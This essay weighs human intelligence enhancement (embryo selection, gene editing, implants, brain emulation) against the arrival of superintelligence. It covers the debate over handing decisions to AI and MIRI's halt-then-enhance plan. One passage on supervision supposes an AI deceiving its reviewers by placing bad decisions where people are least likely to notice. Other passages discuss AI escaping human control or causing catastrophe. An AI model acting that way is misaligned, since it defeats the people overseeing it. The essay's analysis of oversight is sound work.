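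Gene editing could change an embryo's DNA. *Embryo editing for intelligence* points out that this can work on a single embryo, whereas selection needs several to choose from. But most variants have tiny effects. If each edit added a fifth of an IQ point, a gain of 50 points would take 250 edits, any of which could go wrong. Editors would also need to know which variants affect IQ. Selection doesn't require this, because an embryo inherits long stretches of DNA together, so a variant can predict IQ just by being near one that affects it. Jonathan Anomaly of Herasight says in SynBioBeta's *Herasight Develops Genetic Tests for Embryos That Can Reduce Disease* that editing many sites at once "may be quite a few years away".

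### Drugs, gene editing and new cells for adults

Drugs are the quickest option and probably the weakest. Bostrom thought they had little promise. One of the better candidates is creatine, a common sports supplement. *SRG 4* says the independent researcher Gwern Branwen would not be surprised if it gave normal people an extra 3 IQ points. A commenter there puts the average gain from correcting iodine deficiency at 3 to 4 points. That is a good reason to iodise salt, but it doesn't help people who already get enough iodine.

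Evolution may explain why no pill has done much better. If a simple chemical change made brains smarter without drawbacks, natural selection would probably have found it already. Benson-Tilsen calls this Algernon's law, and it has exceptions. For instance, a change that needed too much energy when people were often short of food might not be a problem now. The argument is a reason to expect small gains from drugs, but it doesn't rule out large ones.

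Benson-Tilsen expects little from stimulating the brain through the skull with magnetic fields or ultrasound. He thinks it might remove inhibitions that stop people thinking at their best, but doubts it would make them capable of better thinking than that. He is more interested in signalling molecules, which the body uses to switch large groups of genes on and off. A drug that copied the right signal might give adults back some of a child's ability to learn. But nobody has identified such a signal, and adults may have permanently lost some of the long-range connections that children learn with.

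Gene editing in adults would try to put IQ-raising variants into existing brain cells. Benson-Tilsen's optimistic ceiling is a gain of two to three standard deviations, or 30 to 45 IQ points. The gene editors would have to reach a large share of the brain's cells without damaging their DNA. Many of the relevant genes act during childhood, so editing them later would achieve much less.

Surgeons might instead add new neurons, perhaps more than 100 million. *Scientists Created Mice With Half-Human Brains* (Hashemi, September 2026) describes mice with a cortex grown from human-derived cells, which researchers made to study brain disease. The mice are good evidence that human tissue can grow on a large scale inside another animal's brain. Adding tissue to a healthy adult is a different problem, because the new cells would have to make useful connections with a brain that already works. One researcher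 who moved from enhancement to AI alignment replied to Benson-Tilsen that badly connected neurons can do more harm than having too few.

### Are adult methods really faster?

A method that works on adults would avoid the wait for children to grow up, but Benson-Tilsen argued in 2026 that inventing one would probably take decades without an effort on the scale of the Manhattan Project.

His main reason is data. Billions of people already carry different combinations of genes, so researchers can learn which combinations go with high intelligence without running an experiment. Nobody has a comparable dataset on what makes adults smarter. A researcher who tried a treatment on a volunteer might wait a year for a single result, which could just reflect practice at taking IQ tests. Researchers can use animals to check a treatment's safety, but not to test whether it makes people smarter.

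Each attempt would also be slow. Developing a new treatment can take months or years, and the volunteer may then need years to learn to think in new ways. Adult brains change their connections less readily than children's, and the skull and the blood-brain barrier make it hard to deliver anything to them. Stem cell researchers get feedback faster because they can do most of their work in dishes and animals. Their work also has a large market, because the techniques that might raise intelligence would also help parents avoid disease in their children.

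The argument about data is strong for modest genetic gains but weaker for the extreme ones Benson-Tilsen wants, because there are no natural examples of those either. A laboratory that tried to produce a child with such gains would also have to wait years to find out how well it had succeeded.

People who expect AGI soon reply that only methods that work on adults can matter. The researcher who warned about badly connected neurons thinks there isn't time for even one generation to grow up. He sees more potential in implants than Benson-Tilsen does, because surgeons have been conservative and have mostly worked in brain areas that handle movement and the senses. Benson-Tilsen accepts much of this, and says he would probably join a well-funded crash programme for adults if one existed.

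The disagreement therefore depends on how likely an adult method is to work. Suppose one appeared in 2036 and its users needed two years to benefit. On the timelines given earlier, superintelligence has about a 25 per cent chance of arriving after 2038. If a strong germline method produced its first baby in 2036, that child would turn 20 in 2056, and superintelligence might have a 10 per cent chance of arriving after that. For equal gains, the adult method is the better choice if it is at least 40 per cent as likely as the germline method to be ready by 2036. That is a demanding standard for treatments that have never raised a healthy person's intelligence by much, so Benson-Tilsen's preference for the germline method is reasonable even though it would probably arrive too late.

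### Running a brain on a computer

A whole brain emulation would not have to grow up, so an emulated researcher could start work at once. Operators could also copy the emulation or run it faster on better hardware.

The most recent technical roadmap, *State of Brain Emulation 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025), distinguishes an emulation, which reproduces what happens inside the brain, from a simulation, which only has to produce similar outputs. To emulate a brain, researchers must record the activity of its neurons, map the connections between them, and build a working model from both kinds of data.

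Researchers have made the most progress on mapping brains. Januszewski and Jain present a map of a male fruit fly’s brain and central nervous system, which has more than 166,000 neurons, in *5 amazing visuals show how the male fruit fly’s brain map* (2026). Zanichelli and colleagues list no complete map of a larger animal. The largest detailed human map covers about one cubic millimetre, or 0.00007 per cent of the brain. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025) shows the cost of mapping a neuron falling from about $16,000 in 1986 towards $1 by 2030. Even at $1 per neuron, mapping the 86 billion neurons in a human brain would cost $86 billion.

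Costs could fall faster than that. The Wellcome Trust estimated in 2023 that mapping a whole mouse brain would take up to 17 years and cost at least $7 billion, mostly to pay people to check the computer's tracing. Schons, in *Building Brains on a Computer*, now thinks about five years and $100 million would be enough, thanks to better microscopy and AI that does much of the checking.

The largest brain simulation already has as many neurons as a human brain. In 2024 a team at Fudan University in China simulated 86 billion neurons on 14,000 graphics chips, taking ten hours to simulate five minutes of brain time. But the team had guessed the wiring from an MRI scan a million times too coarse to show single cells, and gave each neuron only a fifth to a tenth of its real connections. The result shows that computers can handle a model of that size, but it is weak evidence about whether the model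 would think.

A fly is a better test because researchers know its wiring. In March 2026 the company Eon Systems connected a model of 139,255 fly neurons to a simulated body, which walked and groomed itself, according to Nexithon Technologies' *The Fly in the Machine* (2026). Each neuron in this type of model follows a simple rule:

τ × dV/dt = −(V − V₀) + I

Here V is the neuron's voltage, V₀ is its resting level, I is the input from other neurons and τ sets how quickly the voltage leaks away. When V reaches a threshold, the neuron fires and resets. The rule doesn't change the strength of connections, so the simulated fly can't form memories. A human emulation with the same limitation might behave plausibly for a few minutes, but it could not do research.

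To fix this, researchers would have to learn how connections change over hours and days, but the methods that show single connections destroy the tissue, so nobody can look at the same connection twice. Recordings of activity are also far less complete than the maps. Even in the worm *C. elegans*, researchers have recorded only around half of its about 300 neurons at once.

Schons expects a human emulation within the next few decades but not the next few years, and the Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* gives a similar date. A 2026 memo, *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, concludes that AGI will almost certainly come first. It estimates that developing an emulation would probably take a year or more even with superintelligent help, because preparing tissue, growing neurons and testing the process on mice all take time. A single emulation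 running at normal speed would need 10,000 to 40,000 high-end AI chips.

### How the routes compare

The dates below are judgements about when each route could first help with difficult research. They assume ordinary funding, no help from superintelligence, and 20 years for a child to grow up. The implant is there for comparison.

| Route | Possible gain | Earliest plausible date | Evidence | Main bottleneck |
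|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drugs and stimulation | A few IQ points | Now | Weak in healthy adults | No known way to improve a healthy brain by much |
| Brain implant | None shown for reasoning | Early 2030s | Patients can type and speak | A use that improves thinking |
| Gene editing in adults | 30–45 points at the very most | About 2040 | No test of intelligence in people | Reaching enough brain cells safely |
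| Cell transplants in adults | Unknown | 2040s | Human-derived tissue in mice | Useful connections with the existing brain |
| Embryo selection | 5–7 points from ten embryos | About 2047 | Sibling data, but no follow-up of selected children | Few embryos, then childhood |
| Whole brain emulation | Very large, through copying and speed | Late 2040s | A simulated fly that can't learn | Data on how neurons behave and change |
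| Iterated selection | 50 points in theory | About 2056 | Polygenic scores stretched far beyond their data | Healthy eggs and sperm from stem cells, then childhood |
| Editing many genes in embryos | Similar in theory | Late 2050s | Little evidence on which variants to edit | Hundreds of safe edits, then childhood |

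## If superintelligence comes first, is human enhancement pointless?

Human enhancement probably wouldn't be pointless if superintelligence came first, but it would lose one of its main purposes, because enhanced people would have little chance of making discoveries that AI couldn't make sooner. They might still be better than other people at supervising AI and deciding what it should do, and they might value a sharper mind for its own sake. How much these benefits are worth depends on whether the AI is safe and how much say people keep once it is smarter than they are.

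### How Musk's deadline slipped

Vinge and Bostrom had already written about whether superintelligence or human enhancement would come first, but Elon Musk brought the question to a much wider audience. Axios' *Elon Musk's plan to merge with AI* (2019) describes Neuralink's medical uses as a stepping stone for Musk. In 2018 he said the company's ultimate goal was long-term symbiosis with AI.

Later in 2019, Musk said in the Lex Fridman Podcast episode *Elon Musk* that people should have a brain interface "before the singularity, or at least not long after it", to reduce the risk to humanity. He used "singularity" to mean the arrival of digital superintelligence, after which he expected events to become extremely unstable. He wanted a robot to do the surgery, as routinely as laser eye surgery, so that a large number of people could have a say in the future. A few successful implants by then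 would therefore not have been enough. He put the chance of success only "above zero percent".

Brown's *Elon Musk says Neuralink could bring A.I. ‘superintelligence’ to the brain* reports the interview and quotes the roboticist Noel Sharkey, who had called the whole plan "nonsense". Sharkey thought unjust automated decisions and autonomous weapons deserved the attention instead.

In June 2025 Musk spoke at Y Combinator's AI Startup School. According to a Chinese translation of the talk, *Elon Musk:數位超級智慧、多行星生命、如何發揮作用* (2025), he now expected superintelligence to arrive before Neuralink was in wide use, and long before implants made anyone much smarter. Summify's English summary, *Elon Musk*, also puts superintelligence before wide adoption of Neuralink. Musk still thought implants would eventually make people much smarter, and that Neuralink might at least help people appreciate the AI.

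Together, his two statements imply that Neuralink will miss its original deadline. Implants that come long after superintelligence can't do much about the instability he worried about in 2019.

Musk's prediction that superintelligence will arrive before brain-computer interfaces matter is more credible than his dates. He expected superintelligence, which he defined as being smarter than any person at everything, in 2025, or in 2026 at the latest. Less than four weeks of 2026 remain, and the best models still fall short of Epoch AI's standard for an employee. Even if superintelligence takes several more years, it still looks likely to come first. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Calls Neuralink 'Jesus-Level Technology'* reports that Neuralink's president plans to start putting implants in healthy people by 2030, but those implants are unlikely to improve anyone's thinking.

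### Would enhanced people have anything to add?

People who call enhancement moot often run together three claims that need separate answers:

- Enhanced people would contribute nothing that AI couldn't do better.
- AI would invent better enhancement than people can, so it is cheaper to wait.
- If AI goes wrong, nobody will be left to enhance.

The claim that enhanced people would contribute nothing is most convincing for research and other productive work. In chess, human advice stopped being useful once the programs were strong enough. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, expects something similar in science. Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, recalls Amodei's 2024 suggestion that AI systems could take the professor's role in a laboratory and give orders to the people working there. An extra 20 IQ points might make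 someone a better assistant in that laboratory, but the AI would still direct the work.

Musk took this claim to its limit in the 2025 talk. He guessed that in a civilisation that uses all the energy of its star, people would account for about a billionth of the intelligence, even if everyone had an IQ of 1,000. An IQ of 1,000 has no real meaning, since it would be 60 standard deviations above average, but his conclusion is hard to avoid on that scale. Eight billion brains use about 160 billion watts, at 20 watts each, and the Sun gives off more than two million billion times as much. But such a civilisation is a very long way off, so his guess has little bearing on the first years after superintelligence arrives.

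In those years, AI might be better than people at everything and still be in short supply. Suppose that in an hour an AI can do 100 units of research or 100 of checking, while a person can do one of research or two of checking. If the person does two units of checking, the AI has time for two more units of research. If the person's ability doubled, the AI could do another two. The person is still useful, but adds only 2 per cent to what one AI can do, and a few more copies of the AI would make that negligible.

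Access to AI may be a bigger problem than its total supply. In *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, Castro (2026) notes reports that employees at Anthropic and OpenAI have questioned whether their companies can safely release some internal models. If the best models stay inside a few companies, everyone else will have to use weaker ones, and their own abilities will matter more. Musk gave a similar reason for Neuralink in Axios' *Elon Musk*, where he hoped for a "democratization of intelligence" so that governments and large corporations would not monopolize it. An implant would help only if it improved the user's own thinking. If it merely connected them to a company's AI, the company could still restrict the service or switch it off.

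People might also keep making the decisions even if a superintelligence does most of the thinking. A company's directors do very little of its thinking, but they can still decide to close a factory. In 2019 Musk said the limbic system steers the cortex in much the same way, but nobody has shown how to give people that kind of control over a superintelligence. If people do keep it, being smarter could help them use it well.

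### Could people leave enhancement to AI?

A superintelligence that was better than people at research could presumably invent better ways to enhance them. In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei predicted that powerful AI could fit 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into five to ten. *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026) quotes some of the results he thought possible, including the "elimination of most cancer" and a "doubling of the human lifespan". In *The Gentle Singularity* (2025), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, imagined a major breakthrough in materials science one year leading to true high-bandwidth brain-computer interfaces the next. Both men run companies that sell AI, and nobody can test either forecast yet.

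If they are right, how much waiting delays enhancement depends mainly on when superintelligence arrives. Suppose a method of enhancement needs 20 years of ordinary research, and superintelligence makes the work ten times as fast, as Amodei's figures imply. If superintelligence arrives at the end of 2030, researchers who start now will have done four years of work by then. They will finish the other 16 years' worth in 1.6 years, by the summer of 2032. Researchers who wait for the AI before starting will finish at the end of 2032, only about five months later.

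Waiting delays the method much more if superintelligence is late and the project is short. If the method needs ten years of research and superintelligence arrives at the end of 2045, starting now produces the method at the end of 2036, while waiting produces it at the end of 2046.

AI can't speed up everything tenfold, either. How far it can shorten clinical trials is uncertain, and it can't make a child grow up in two years. Conceiving genetically enhanced children a year later therefore delays their adulthood by a year, although this would matter less if the AI found an enhancement method that worked on adults.

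These calculations leave out any benefit of having smarter people before superintelligence arrives. If people need to be smarter to build it safely, enhancement has to come first.

Waiting also requires that the AI be safe and that people still direct it. *Machines of Loving Grace*, in a passage Mills cites, describes a possible economy in which AI systems distribute resources according to what they think makes sense to reward in people, perhaps using principles derived from human values. People there might get enhancement only if the AI thought it was worth providing. A kind AI might well provide it, but it might also conclude that people were happier without it, and they would have little ability to challenge that decision.

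A commenter on Benson-Tilsen's overview of enhancement methods was surprised that it didn't include leaving the problem to a sufficiently advanced AI of the near future. Benson-Tilsen asked whether this meant doing nothing or speeding up AI research, which seemed bad to him. He accepted that AI might help with parts of the work, but thought people probably didn't need it and should start now. He added that if everyone was still alive afterwards, there would still be a lot of research for people to do.

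The commenter denied suggesting either of those things. They replied that frontier AI would inevitably become one of the technologies enhancement researchers use, and that the next few years would largely settle how effective it was. This is more modest than claiming superintelligence will do all the work, and it is compatible with starting now. Better AI tools would make each researcher more productive, which is a reason to have laboratories, volunteers and data ready for them. Benson-Tilsen was too quick to equate the suggestion with doing nothing. But he had a good point about people who do just wait, because they will have nothing to fall back on if the AI is late or dangerous.

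### What if AI goes wrong?

If a misaligned AI kills everyone, nobody will benefit from enhancement after that, but the same is true of pensions and universities, so this is hardly a reason to single out enhancement. In the 2025 talk, Musk put the chance of annihilation at 10 to 20 per cent. On those odds, a benefit that comes only after superintelligence loses 10 to 20 per cent of its expected value.

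Enhancement would be pointless only if catastrophe were almost certain and smarter people could not make it less likely. Some of the people most worried about catastrophe think smarter people could make it less likely. If Anyone Builds It, a site that accompanies a book predicting that superintelligence would kill everyone, expresses this view.

Work on human enhancement may still matter because human ability may affect whether AI goes well or badly. One argument against such work is that AI will provide enhancement if it goes well, and nobody will be alive to use it if it goes badly. But there are also outcomes in between, in which people survive, perhaps very comfortably, with little control over their future.

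In *Handing over humanity*, Teslo (2026) describes a conversation with someone building AI at a big lab who expected a benevolent AI to rule. He said he didn't prefer this, but he saw no other option once superintelligence existed, and it was much better than everyone dying. Teslo had heard similar views from others since moving to San Francisco three weeks earlier. This sample is small and unrepresentative, but other people in the industry have described the same attitude.

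### The argument over handing decisions to AI

In a lecture at Harvard in October 2026, Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, said the AI industry had largely accepted that machines would replace people as the driving force of society. He called this view the "silent consensus" and urged his audience to reject it. According to The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026), he thought people shared the view because it seemed inevitable, even if they didn't think it was good. Ball turned the lecture into an essay, *The Silent Consensus* (2026), adding that the views were his own and not necessarily OpenAI's.

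On 25 November Mills reported that some Anthropic employees thought humanity would hand authority to superintelligent systems, and in many cases should, provided it could do so safely. Mills also cited Amodei's February remark that society would want to turn "life-critical, safety-critical cases" over to AI.

Supporters of handing decisions to AI compare it to self-driving cars. They argue that once statistics show the cars are safer than human drivers, it makes sense for people to drive much less. This works for driving because nearly everyone wants fewer crashes and anyone can count them. But people disagree about what a good result would be when a government divides money between the young and the old, so no safety record could show that an AI should make that decision for them.

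Other AI leaders supported human control. Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta's AI work, wrote that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". Altman called a gradual handover a "terrible idea".

Amodei replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. He opposes letting AI govern society, but thinks it is often desirable to let AI complete a task such as designing a cancer drug. He also wanted people to supervise AI that helps build more powerful AI. Axios stood by its original report. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*, quotes Amodei's complaint that rival executives repeat slogans about human control "without actually doing anything different in their products".

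These executives all have commercial reasons to say they favour human control. Anthropic had gone public the week before, and Mills reports that some AI leaders privately fear that talk of a handover is adding to a public backlash. Their statements are weak evidence of what their companies will do, but better evidence that the role of human judgement is still in dispute, even among people who expect superintelligence soon. Altman, Wang and Amodei all say publicly that they want people to stay in charge, which would require people who are capable of it.

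### Could smarter people supervise AI better?

Amodei's defence of human control is mostly about legitimacy. He has said that people will want to stay in charge in many cases even if they make worse decisions. On this view they don't need to earn control by becoming smarter, just as nobody has to pass an intelligence test to vote. But people who can't follow the options may approve whatever the AI recommends, which would make their control nominal. Castro quotes the historian Yuval Noah Harari, whose biggest fear is that within five to 20 years nobody will understand finance, politics or science any more.

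Enhancement might help people recognise more of an AI's mistakes. Suppose an AI makes thousands of decisions a day, 5 per cent of which are bad. A reviewer checks 48 of them at random, one every ten minutes for eight hours. If the reviewer recognises every bad decision they see, the chance of finding at least one is 1 − 0.95⁴⁸, or about 91 per cent. If they recognise only one in five, it falls to 1 − 0.99⁴⁸, or 38 per cent. Five such reviewers would bring it back to 91 per cent. But if nobody can recognise a bad decision, hiring more reviewers won't help, and the reviewers would have to be smarter or have better tools.

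This assumes the bad decisions are spread at random. An AI trying to deceive its reviewers would put them where people were least likely to notice, so the reviewers would need to be even more capable.

Other AI systems could do much of the reviewing, and they will probably be cheaper than enhanced people and available sooner. Judges and company directors already rely on experts whose work they couldn't do themselves. This can work if they have an independent way to tell which experts to trust, but that would be difficult if all the experts were AI systems with the same flaw. The gain from embryo selection is too small to help much. Strong augmentation might help a lot, though perhaps only for a few years, since AI would keep improving.

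A limit on AI's abilities would make the benefit of human enhancement last longer. On 30 November, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Greg Brockman called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes "relative to people". *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that they want AI labs to agree on the limits, with safeguards required before each increase in capability.

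Under a rule like this, making people smarter could raise the limit on AI. Suppose the labs allowed AI to be at most ten times as capable as the best human experts, on some agreed scale. If enhancement made those experts 20 per cent more capable, the limit would rise by 20 per cent too. A company that wanted to build more powerful AI would then have a reason to pay for human enhancement, which Altman and Brockman probably did not intend.

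Musk is gloomier about people's chances of keeping control. Mills reports that Musk recently repeated his view that superintelligence will make the human race "like pet Labradors", although he also backs technology to amplify the brain. If the gap is that large, enhanced humans would probably still be too far behind to have much say in decisions.

### What enhancement is worth to the person who has it

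Some reasons for wanting a better mind don't depend on competing with AI or controlling it. People still enjoy getting better at chess, although a phone can beat the world champion. A mathematician might want to understand the proof of the Riemann hypothesis even though Claude helped find it.

Musk hopes Neuralink will help people appreciate AI. Fortune (2022) quotes him saying that "we will be left behind" even if AI is benign, but that with a brain-machine interface people could "go along for the ride". Fortune objects that superintelligent machines could just as easily use two-way implants to control people. So even someone who wanted an implant just for enjoyment would have to trust the AI it connected them to, whereas a drug or a genetic change wouldn't connect them to anything.

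Many healthy people could wait for these benefits. A 25-year-old who wants a better memory loses little by getting it from a safe AI in 2035 instead of from human researchers in 2034. But an 80-year-old who is losing their memory may not live that long, nor may someone with ALS, which usually kills within a few years. A treatment that arrives before superintelligence could help them a great deal, even if AI later invents a much better one.

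## Is augmentation a worthwhile hedge against AI going badly?

Augmentation is probably worth a small share of the money spent on reducing the danger from AI. Very few people work on it for this purpose, and it could matter a great deal if alignment turned out to be too hard for researchers of present-day ability. But it would help mainly if superintelligence arrived late or governments halted work on it, and even then it might fail. Augmentation's best-known supporters don't expect superintelligence to arrive late, and they want governments to halt the work.

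### Halt first, then make people smarter

Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2000 to bring about smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible, because he assumed that greater intelligence would lead to greater morality. He later decided that this was completely wrong, and around 2003 the institute turned to alignment. His colleague Nate Soares wrote in 2020 that MIRI's latest research push had "largely failed", and by 2024 the institute's main aim was an international agreement to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI (MIRI, 2024).

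Staff at the institute disagreed about what should follow a halt. Soares and Yudkowsky thought people shouldn't attempt alignment at their current level of ability. They wanted researchers to enhance human minds first, for instance through brain emulation, and have the resulting smarter people work on alignment.

*Why would making humans smarter help?*, a page on the website for the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, explains the plan. Governments would shut down the companies trying to build superintelligence. Researchers would then make many people much smarter, and those people would spend years or decades learning how to build a superintelligence that is aligned and stays that way.

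The halt has to come first because Soares and Yudkowsky don't expect enhanced people to win a race against AI companies. Even someone smarter than Einstein probably couldn't design a safe superintelligence in six years while companies rushed to build an unsafe one. Because the halt comes first, the plan doesn't depend on AI being far away. MIRI's researchers gave a median estimate of nine years until AGI in an autumn 2023 poll. Soares and Yudkowsky consider enhancement the most promising of several things the world could try during a halt, but they invite people who dislike it to support the halt anyway.

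They think alignment can be solved in principle, but they worry that researchers can't yet tell a real solution from one that merely sounds right. Alchemists had the same trouble, since many sincerely believed they were close to turning lead into gold. Their mistakes did limited damage and chemistry eventually recovered, but a mistake about the goals of the first superintelligence might leave nobody to correct it.

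Some people need much less correction from experiments than others. Einstein worked out general relativity from a few hints in the evidence, decades before anyone could test it with a clock in orbit. Yudkowsky and Soares hope that people a step or two more capable than him would notice when they were rationalising and would no longer feel sure of ideas that don't work.

The weakest part of the plan is the assumption that smarter people would also have good enough judgement. Highly intelligent people can still misjudge their own ideas. Einstein, for example, spent much of his later life on a unified theory that never succeeded. Smarter people would probably make fewer mistakes, but that is far from getting something right on the first attempt.

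A commenter on MIRI's update thought people might not need enhancement at all. The commenter estimated that only 10 to 20 people had tried original approaches to alignment, and that many of them shared the same basic assumptions. Similarly, physicists in the late nineteenth century spent decades searching for the ether because they were committed to the idea of absolute rest. If alignment researchers have the wrong concepts, a few more people with different ones could make rapid progress, and paying them would be far cheaper than creating geniuses. That is a good reason to fund unusual alignment research as well as enhancement, though the right concepts may still be out of reach.

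### Why people might be safer to improve than machines

Augmentation starts with a human mind, whose motives other people broadly understand. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that enhanced people would have essentially the same brain structure and emotions as everyone else. When an AI has been trained to sound friendly, they consider its friendly text poor evidence of what it would do with more power.

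Enhancing researchers would also require a much smaller change than making them superintelligent. They would only need to be smart enough to build a superintelligence deliberately, instead of growing one through training and hoping it has the right goals.

People have some experience of judging one another's character. *Enhancing Human Minds for the Alignment Problem*, from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, notes that some very smart people are very altruistic, and that others have at least a chance of telling who is kind and who is closer to a sociopath. Yudkowsky and Soares, who use the piece to ask funders and scientists to get in touch, would start with visibly altruistic people, enhance them slowly and put them in a well-designed institution, though they accept that it's reasonable to worry about a power grab.

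The philosopher Joe Carlsmith agrees that inherited human motives are the main attraction. But in *Paths and waystations in AI safety*, he points out that people feel safe around one another largely because no individual has the option of taking over the world. There is little evidence about how ordinary human motives would hold up if someone had that option. Brain emulation adds another difficulty, because a copy that reproduced a person's abilities but distorted their values would be much closer to an ordinary AI.

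In *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods*, Benson-Tilsen sets a target of seven standard deviations above average intelligence, or an IQ of 205, because he thinks no one now alive could solve the philosophical problems in the few decades available. If a genetic method raised the average IQ of a group of children to 150 without changing the spread, 205 would be about 3.7 standard deviations above their average, and about one in 8,000 would reach it. If the method raised the average only to 120, about one in 140 million would.

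IQ tests can't measure scores this high, and nobody knows whether scores would still follow a bell curve at that level. Still, small gains clearly won't produce the people Benson-Tilsen has in mind. Embryo selection currently adds five to seven points, so as a hedge it is mainly useful for developing techniques that stronger methods could also use.

### How neglected is it?

Benson-Tilsen argues in *New cause area* that donors who care about the danger from AI have hardly considered augmentation. Part of his reasoning is that if each donor sees that AI safety matters more and gives everything to it, augmentation gets almost nothing, even though each might agree that it deserved something.

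One exception among funders is the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which distributes money from the investor Jaan Tallinn. It set aside $2–4 million for human self-enhancement in 2026, out of an expected total of $20–40 million. If an enhancement researcher costs $200,000 a year, $3 million would pay for 15 researchers for a year. By comparison, *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* (2025) estimates that about 1,100 people worked full-time on AI safety in 2025, up from 400 in 2022.

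The first few people in a field usually each achieve more than the thousandth. If a field's total benefit rises with the logarithm of the number of people in it, one more person adds k/n, where n is the number already there and k is how much the field matters. With 15 people in enhancement and 1,100 in AI safety, one more person adds k/15 in enhancement and k/1,100 in AI safety, where each field has its own k. Enhancement could therefore matter only 1/73 as much as AI safety, and one more person would still do as much good there.

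That ratio overstates the case for enhancement. Other donors and laboratories also contribute, and investors put far more into implant companies. Nearly all of that money goes to devices for patients, but some of the technology could help enhancement too. The logarithm also assumes that the first 15 people have something useful to do, but a field can be empty because nobody knows how to make progress in it.

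They can probably do something useful in genetics and stem cells, where Benson-Tilsen can name particular gaps in the research, but his answer is less clear for implants. In *SFF's HSEE grant round; human intelligence amplification projects I'd like to see* (2026), written when he was one of the people recommending grants for the fund, he says he doesn't know how to speed up implant development or how implants would greatly raise intelligence, and he would like someone to analyse that question. One possibility is that artificial connections between brain regions might help people think, because evolution devoted a lot of the brain to long-distance wiring. He would also fund tests that can detect a genuine gain in ability, since without them nobody could tell whether an adult treatment had worked.

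A commenter on *New cause area* suggested a cheaper way to raise IQ. The Lead Exposure Elimination Project, a charity, can apparently do it for less than a dollar a point by reducing lead poisoning. Benson-Tilsen called this fantastic if true. But the hedge depends on having more people of extremely high intelligence, whereas removing lead restores ability that children would otherwise have lost, and offers no further gains once the lead is gone.

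### What is an earlier rescue worth?

In *The benefit of intervening sooner*, Benson-Tilsen (writing as TsviBT) also tried to calculate how much the world would gain if a plan that prevents catastrophe finished a few years earlier. The answer depends on the hazard rate, the chance that superintelligence arrives in a given year if it hasn't already.

With a constant hazard rate h, the chance that superintelligence still hasn't arrived after t years is (1 − h)ᵗ. If smarter people rescue the world in year a instead of year b, the earlier date makes a difference only when superintelligence would have arrived between the two. The gain is therefore

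(1 − h)ᵃ − (1 − h)ᵇ

Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 5 per cent a year. A rescue in year 40 instead of year 50 then raises the chance of avoiding catastrophe by about five percentage points, from 7.7 per cent (0.95⁵⁰) to 12.9 per cent (0.95⁴⁰).

This assumes that the hazard rate never changes, that superintelligence is always fatal if it comes first, and that augmentation always works if it comes first. The last two assumptions are easy to relax. If superintelligence has a 50 per cent chance of causing ruin, and augmentation has a 20 per cent chance of preventing it, the gain shrinks to 0.5 × 0.2, or a tenth, of its original size.

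| Hazard rate | Even odds of arrival within | Gain from year 40, not 50 | A tenth of that | Gain from year 10, not 15 | A tenth of that |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 13.5 years | 5.2 points | 0.5 | 13.5 points | 1.4 |
| 10% | 6.6 years | 1.0 | 0.1 | 14.3 | 1.4 |
| 20% | 3.1 years | 0.01 | 0.001 | 7.2 | 0.7 |

The gains for year 10 shrink little even when AI is close, but they depend on smarter people having worked out by the end of 2036 how to keep AI from going badly. That would take a powerful way to enhance adults' intelligence within the next few years, and researchers don't have one. Year 40 is more realistic for genetic methods, since the children must grow up and then solve a problem that no one else has solved.

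Benson-Tilsen allows for this delay in a fuller model. For the first 20 years after a method exists, the people it helps have no chance of solving alignment. They then work through ten stages of research that take two years each on average, so they solve alignment about 40 years after the method exists. At a hazard rate of 5 per cent, having the method in year 10 instead of year 15 saves 1.8 points, and at 3 per cent it saves 3.1. He says the model is arguably optimistic, because it makes success within 50 years very likely. Dividing by ten, as before, reduces the 1.8 points to about 0.2.

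A constant hazard rate is the most misleading assumption, because hardly anyone knows the rate. Suppose someone considers 5, 10 and 20 per cent equally likely. A rescue in year 40 instead of year 50 is then worth two percentage points, which is the average of the gains at the three rates. Calculating the gain from the average rate, about 12 per cent, would wrongly give only half a point. The 5 per cent case accounts for 84 per cent of the two-point gain, so the benefit is concentrated in futures where AI arrives late, as it should be for a hedge.

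The timelines given earlier, which put the chance of superintelligence arriving after 2056 at about 10 per cent, lead to much the same result. If the hazard rate is 3 per cent a year from then on, moving a rescue from the end of 2076 to the end of 2066 adds 1.9 percentage points, or about 0.2 after dividing by ten.

If ruin means that everyone dies, 0.2 percentage points is about 16 million lives. That would justify spending a lot of money on a programme that could bring the rescue forward by ten years. A few million dollars probably can't do that, and Benson-Tilsen acknowledges that even five years might be implausible. Multiplying by eight billion people makes every other way of reducing the risk look valuable too, so it doesn't show that augmentation is better than the alternatives.

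### What would a pause be for?

A pause makes augmentation far more useful because it lowers the hazard rate. If governments cut the rate from 20 per cent a year to 2, a rescue in year 40 rather than year 50 would gain about eight percentage points before any scaling down, compared with 0.01 at the higher rate.

The pause needs augmentation too, or something else that ends the danger. Even if the chance of superintelligence arriving were only 2 per cent a year, it would be 64 per cent over 50 years and 87 per cent over a century. Treaties lapse, computers get cheaper and people find better algorithms. Benson-Tilsen therefore thinks a pause would be largely wasted if nobody used it to work on a lasting solution.

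He considers a pause that lasts a year longer as valuable as a rescue that comes a year sooner. If a pause stops AI completely for 20 years and the rescue takes 40, there are 20 dangerous years, and at an annual hazard rate of 10 per cent the chance of surviving them is 12 per cent. If the pause lasted 30 years, or the rescue took 30, there would be only ten dangerous years and the chance would rise to 35 per cent. It makes sense to start work on augmentation before anyone agrees to a pause, because some of the research would otherwise take up part of the pause.

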